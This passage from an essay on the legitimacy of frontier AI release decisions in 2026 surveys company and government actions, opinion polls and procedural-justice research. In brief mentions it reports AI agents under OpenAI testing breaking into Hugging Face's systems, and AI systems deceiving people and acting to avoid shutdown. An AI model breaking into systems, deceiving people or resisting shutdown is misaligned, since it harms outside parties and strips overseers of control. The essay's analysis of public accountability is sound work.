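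Such a law would make these decisions much more legitimate, because an agency acting under it would have derived authority over Americans. The timing is also good. Johnson notes that voters' anger about AI had helped shape the midterm elections a few weeks earlier, and that the House's new Democratic majority had promised to make AI regulation a priority. The law would do less for people in other countries. The agency could let a company release a model that mainly endangered them, and they couldn't vote against the legislators who had created the agency.

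OpenAI's statement came out a few hours after Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, even if it seems to behave perfectly. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, as a starting measure alongside other tests. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

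In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full, Altman added that society would soon have to choose how far beyond human intelligence it was willing to let AI go. He is right that engineers have no special claim to settle this. But his post didn't say how society would decide, and the statement presents its two principles as a basis for shared industry standards. If the companies agree on the limits among themselves, they may slow down together, which would ease OpenAI's worry about its rivals. But the public would have no more say than before, and would face a united industry instead of several competitors.

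### Whether the leaders want to shut out their rivals

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that a law aimed at companies with many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and keep others out. He also complained that Amodei had written pages about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

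The complaint about rivals is partly right, because some costs of regulation are about the same for large and small companies. If tests and audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, and a company with $500 million would spend 10%. Anthropic had just raised about $81 billion on the stock market and could easily afford them.

Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, so Argil could keep making its videos. It would affect a newcomer about to reach the frontier, but the waiting period should slow the leaders most, since they have the new models worth using for research. A company that only wanted to protect its lead probably wouldn't propose it. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Zvi, who often criticizes Anthropic harshly, agrees with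 him on both.

A selfish motive wouldn't show that the law was bad. Companies may ask for whatever laws they like, and it is Congress's job to listen to their competitors, and to people who buy from none of them, before it votes. If Anthropic's lawyers drafted thresholds that nobody else involved understood, Le Pogam would be right whatever Amodei had intended.

His complaint about the officials is more serious. In 2026 officials labelled a company a supply chain risk after it refused their terms, suspended its models without publishing their reasons, and kept their review framework secret. This record might reasonably make someone hesitate to give them more power. But no law set out when they could block a model or how a company could appeal. A good statute would at least give a court a standard to hold them to.

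The year's decisions had different strengths, and none of them had the authority of everyone it could seriously affect.

| Decision | Who decided, and by what power | Who could reverse it | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of two military uses, February | Anthropic, by setting its terms of sale | Anthropic | Public reasons and open conditions | A rule from Congress |
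| Supply-chain designation, March | Hegseth, under two procurement statutes | Hegseth, the courts or Congress | The backing of an elected president | A clear basis in those statutes |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic, as owner | Anthropic | A protective purpose and a sensible criterion | An outside check on who got access |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department, under export controls | Commerce Department | Legal authority and an early end | Detailed public reasons and independent review |
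| Staggered release of GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, at the request of White House offices | OpenAI, at least in law | Some link to an elected government | A legal basis and published criteria |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI, as owner | OpenAI or, within the EU, the Commission | A published risk level and limits on hacking | Authority from the people at risk |
| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI, as owner | OpenAI | Objections from its own researchers | A say for anyone outside |
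| Restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, September | Google, as owner | Google | A limit on early exposure | A mandate to choose who went first |
| Release pause and training delay, November | Anthropic, as owner | Anthropic | Public reasons and easy reversal | An outsider with power over when to resume |

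## What the public says and what makes people accept a decision

Few of the people put at risk by the AI decisions of 2026 helped make them, but pollsters have asked many Americans, and some people elsewhere, whom they would trust to decide. Their answers measure perceived legitimacy, which is close to what Weber meant by "legitimacy."

### Whom people would trust

In the largest of these surveys, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic, an AI company, between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15 per cent said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used (Anthropic, 2026), an unflattering result that Anthropic had little reason to invent. By comparison, 19 per cent said they trusted state and local government, 20 per cent the federal government, 20 per cent international bodies and 43 per cent independent experts. These figures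 add up to more than 100, so respondents could evidently choose several answers, but no institution was trusted by half of them.

In March and April 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most "to manage and operate" AI systems as these became more capable. People had to pick one answer from the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". "None of the above" came first. Of the people who chose a kind of organisation, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) treats "none of the above" as having no opinion. That may be right for many people, but someone who distrusted every organisation on the list would have given the same answer, and the two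 groups would react very differently to a new regulator.

The answers also depend on which part of the decision the question covers. When Gallup asked Americans in a 2025 survey who should create the rules for AI safety, 54 per cent chose the government, 53 per cent chose companies working together, and 16 per cent chose each company by itself. But 72 per cent said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release. Many people therefore seem happy for companies to help write the rules, as long as someone else checks that the companies follow them.

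The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults, taken from 29 September to 5 October 2025, in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). When asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first, national government agencies a close second and technology companies fourth. But *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the pollster, Bryson Gillette, shows that companies came first among the 15 per cent of respondents who knew least about AI.

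The pollster measured knowledge by asking what AI can already do, and the correct answers included deceiving people and acting to avoid being shut down. A high score therefore partly reflects a belief that AI is already dangerous, so the poll doesn't establish that people stop trusting the companies once they understand the technology. People who said they had advanced knowledge, used AI often or worked in technology were more open to company involvement, as were people with low scores.

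### After the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,202 American adults from 24 to 27 September. Twenty-four per cent had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74 per cent had not much or none. Eighty-six per cent would require the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

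Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults over four days ending on 20 September. Most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

Most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but many don't trust it to regulate AI well. In 2025, 44 per cent had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47 per cent had little or none, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in late September 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under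 human control. Yet 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party was better at handling it.

These answers are consistent, because trusting someone to decide well is different from believing they have the right to decide. Many people think the tax office is incompetent and still agree that it has the right to collect taxes. A poll about trust alone will therefore understate the legitimacy people see in their government. It may also overstate the legitimacy they see in experts, since someone who trusts a professor's judgment about AI may not want the professor to have a veto.

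Trust can also change within a few years. GovAI (2019), a report from researchers then at Oxford, found that Americans trusted technology companies more than the government to manage AI. By 2025, AI companies ranked last in Anthropic's own survey, though the questions were different, so we can't measure the change exactly. Being more trusted than the government in 2019 didn't give the companies a right to decide.

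### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters have asked how fast AI should develop much more often than they have asked who should decide. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five American polls from 2026.

| Poll | Sample | Answers offered or recorded | Too fast, or should slow down or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Too quickly, too slowly, about the right pace | 59% |
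| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Stop, slow down, keep the current pace, speed up | 55% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace, move faster | 77% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Too fast, not fast enough, about right | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Too quickly, too slowly, about the right pace | 71% |

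CBS News and Quinnipiac both asked what AI companies should do, about a week apart, and their results differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac's question gave a reason for slowing down and suggested the slowdown would be temporary. Some of the difference may have other causes, because the samples differed and OpenAI announced a pause in training around the time of the second poll. Still, a politician who wanted to show a large majority for slowing down could quote only the Quinnipiac result.

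Mentioning a drawback can lower support. *AI Governance*, by fathomai, describes a survey in which 83 per cent of Americans supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence until people understand the risks better. They split almost evenly on whether to support international coordination to manage the slowdown. Support was lowest when the question said that the United States would have to give up some control over its own decisions, although this arrangement would give other countries the most say.

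The way a question is framed can change the level of support for oversight without removing the majority in favour. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June. Support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent depending on the framing, but the institute points out that oversight won every time by at least five to two.

Survey respondents can also choose only from the options they are given. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) records that 52 per cent of 1,330 Americans wanted the federal government, rather than state governments, to take the lead on regulating AI. The question didn't mention an international body or a citizens' assembly, so the result doesn't show how many people would have preferred one.

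In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, voters of both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was for a new organisation started by Alex Bores, whose bid for Congress the AI industry had opposed. Few people would side with the billionaires, and "the public" could mean a referendum, Congress or a jury of citizens. The same voters put AI last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. They may want the public to have the final say without wanting to spend their own time on it.

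### When people side with a company

People who distrust AI companies may still approve of a particular company's decision. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 American adults taken on 25 February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing two military uses of Claude. Fifty-three per cent said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29 per cent said companies must give the military full access.

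In an early March poll reported by Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group, 53 per cent of 1,251 likely voters said the government should not be able to compel AI companies to give unrestricted access for military operations, and 66 per cent said the same about access to analyse Americans' personal data. But in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), only 42 per cent said a company that objects to some military uses of its technology should have the right to decide how that technology is used.

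Two of these polls asked about uses that many people dislike, such as surveillance of Americans, so the answers may reflect opposition to those uses more than support for private companies' right to decide. If Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude to find survivors after an earthquake, fewer people would probably have defended its right to refuse, even though its legal position would have been the same.

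### Outside the United States

Most of these polls surveyed Americans, although most of the people affected are not American. One exception, a spring 2024 survey, asked people in 11 countries about an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. According to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026), a majority supported it in every country, with support at about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea and over 80 per cent in Britain. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, reports that Southeast Asians have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

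A more recent poll, which Public First ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, asked more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States whether to pause the development of more powerful AI. Depending on the country, between 45 and 51 per cent wanted a pause and between 31 and 40 per cent wanted development to continue (Irtafax, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, 2026).

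None of these results shows whether people accept foreigners deciding for them. A German who trusts her own government to regulate AI may still object to a company in San Francisco, or the US Commerce Department, deciding which models German hospitals can use. That would have been a good question to ask after Fable 5 was suspended in June.

### Having a vote and liking the result

Experiments can separate what people think of a procedure from what they think of its result more easily than surveys can. Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson ran one in Swedish schools for *Which Decision-Making Arrangements Generate the Strongest Legitimacy Beliefs?* (2012). They randomly assigned groups of students to different ways of making a shared decision, including voting directly and leaving it to representatives or experts. Personal involvement mattered most, and students who voted directly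 saw the decision as more legitimate than students who had someone else decide for them.

This supports the idea that people accept decisions more readily when they take part. But unlike a classroom vote, which everyone in the class can join, an assembly about a frontier AI model could include very few of the people the model affects. Most would only hear that other citizens had taken part.

Christina Pan, Sahil Yakhmi, Tara Iyer and colleagues tested something closer to that situation in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022). They showed American Facebook users decisions about whether to remove posts, and randomly attributed each decision to paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although the researchers had reason to expect juries to do best because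 they are independent and represent ordinary users. Whether participants agreed with a decision affected their ratings more than who had made it.

Esaiasson, Persson, Gilljam and Torun Lindholm came to a similar conclusion in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019). They combined experiments in which people read about imaginary decisions with field experiments with real ones. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but getting the outcome they wanted was by far the strongest influence.

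An invented example shows what this could mean for an AI company. Suppose people rate their acceptance of a decision from 0 to 10. The baseline is 4, a fair procedure adds 1 point, and getting the outcome they want adds 3. If a company decides in secret and picks the option that 80 per cent of people like, the average rating is 6.4. If an open inquiry picks the option that the other 20 per cent like, perhaps because the evidence shows it is safer, the average is 5.6. A company that wanted acceptance above all would do better to guess which option is popular than to hold the inquiry.

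This counts against the view that good procedures are enough to settle disputes about AI. Abiri relies on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research, which shows that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when authorities give reasons they can understand. The Swedish experiments are consistent with this, but they suggest that the effect is fairly small compared with that of losing. Defenders of fair procedures can reply that every decision has losers, and a fair procedure is the only thing a decider can offer all of them. Fair procedures may also matter more over many decisions than in a single experiment, because people who lose this time can hope to win next time.

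The stakes in these experiments were also low, involving things like a Facebook post or a classroom vote, so the results don't show how much people care about procedure when a release could kill them. People might care less, because they only want the right answer, or much more, because they don't want strangers risking their lives.

### When AI companies ask the public

In 2023, AI companies began trying to involve the public. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. The teams tried online deliberation and other methods, and in January 2024 OpenAI announced a new team to build on their ideas. The research was useful, but OpenAI had said at the outset that the experiments were not intended to bind its decisions, and the grants gave nobody outside the company any power over its next model.

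Anthropic's 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project went further, since Anthropic used the public's principles to train a model. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The model was for research, and Anthropic didn't release it in place of Claude. But according to the model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, Anthropic added a principle from the experiment to Claude's constitution to encourage respect for disability rights. So Abiri's claim that the company's product arm ignored the evidence is a little too strong. The public did change something in a commercial model, though Anthropic chose which of the public's principles to use.

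OpenAI did something similar in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers from its models and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes, put off others and rejected the rest. The participants influenced an important document, but they couldn't appeal when OpenAI rejected a change, and OpenAI hadn't asked them whether to release a model.

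Deliberative polls give people more time to think. Organisers recruit a cross-section of the public, give them balanced information and let them question experts and talk in small groups, then compare their views before and after. Meta and Stanford University held one on generative AI in 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In late 2025 Stanford ran another for several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, in which people from India and the United States discussed what AI agents should do on their behalf. The companies could use the results to design their products, but they did not let the participants make any of the decisions.

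Taiwan's government gave its participants a better chance of changing something. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen people to ask about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. About 450 people then met online in small groups to discuss what to do. They supported making platforms verify advertisers' identities and holding platforms liable for losses. In July the legislature passed a law with provisions on both. The assembly could not make law, and the government might have acted without it, but the people who decided were accountable to Taiwan's voters. The Cambridge review board had influenced the rules for genetic research in the same way.

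Anthropic plans to repeat its large survey regularly. When it published the first results, it wrote that "The direction AI takes should not be set only by the companies building it." The survey can help others influence that direction if Anthropic acts on the results, but its questions were about hopes, fears and trust in general. In April, between the fieldwork and the publication, Anthropic chose who would get Mythos Preview, a decision the 51,993 respondents had not been asked about.

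### Acceptance without power

People can value being heard even when it changes nothing. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley showed this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), an experiment in which students received a target for a task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only after the decision was final, and some not at all. The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was the fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change the target thought it was fairer than those who couldn't speak did.

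A company could exploit this by consulting people about a release it has already decided on. Many of them would leave feeling better about the company, with no more power than before. This is risky, because people who realise that a consultation is a sham can end up angrier than if nobody had asked them. A dishonest company might still try it if the sham was hard to detect, for example because the company alone chose the questions and participants.

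Public acceptance of a decision does not prove that the group had a right to make it. People may accept a release because they don't know the risks, enjoy the product or think objecting is pointless. Someone who has never heard of an AI model's weights can hardly have approved of their publication. When the dangers of a release fall on a minority, a poll of everyone can show a large majority in favour even if that minority objects.

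Public rejection doesn't prove that a decision is illegitimate either. A court that protects an unpopular defendant may lose the public's approval and still have the right to rule as it did. Low trust in AI companies is good evidence that people want someone to check them, but a bad reason to forbid a small company from selling a harmless program that most people dislike.

Whether a consultation shares power depends on what would happen if the participants said no. Suppose Anthropic holds an assembly in January 2027 on whether to resume training its next model. If the company can start training the next morning despite a refusal, the assembly has given it only information and perhaps some goodwill. If a refusal would stop the training until someone other than Anthropic was satisfied with the company's answers to the assembly's objections, the participants would have power over the decision.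 Whether they should have that power would depend on who chose them and whether they could speak for people outside the United States.
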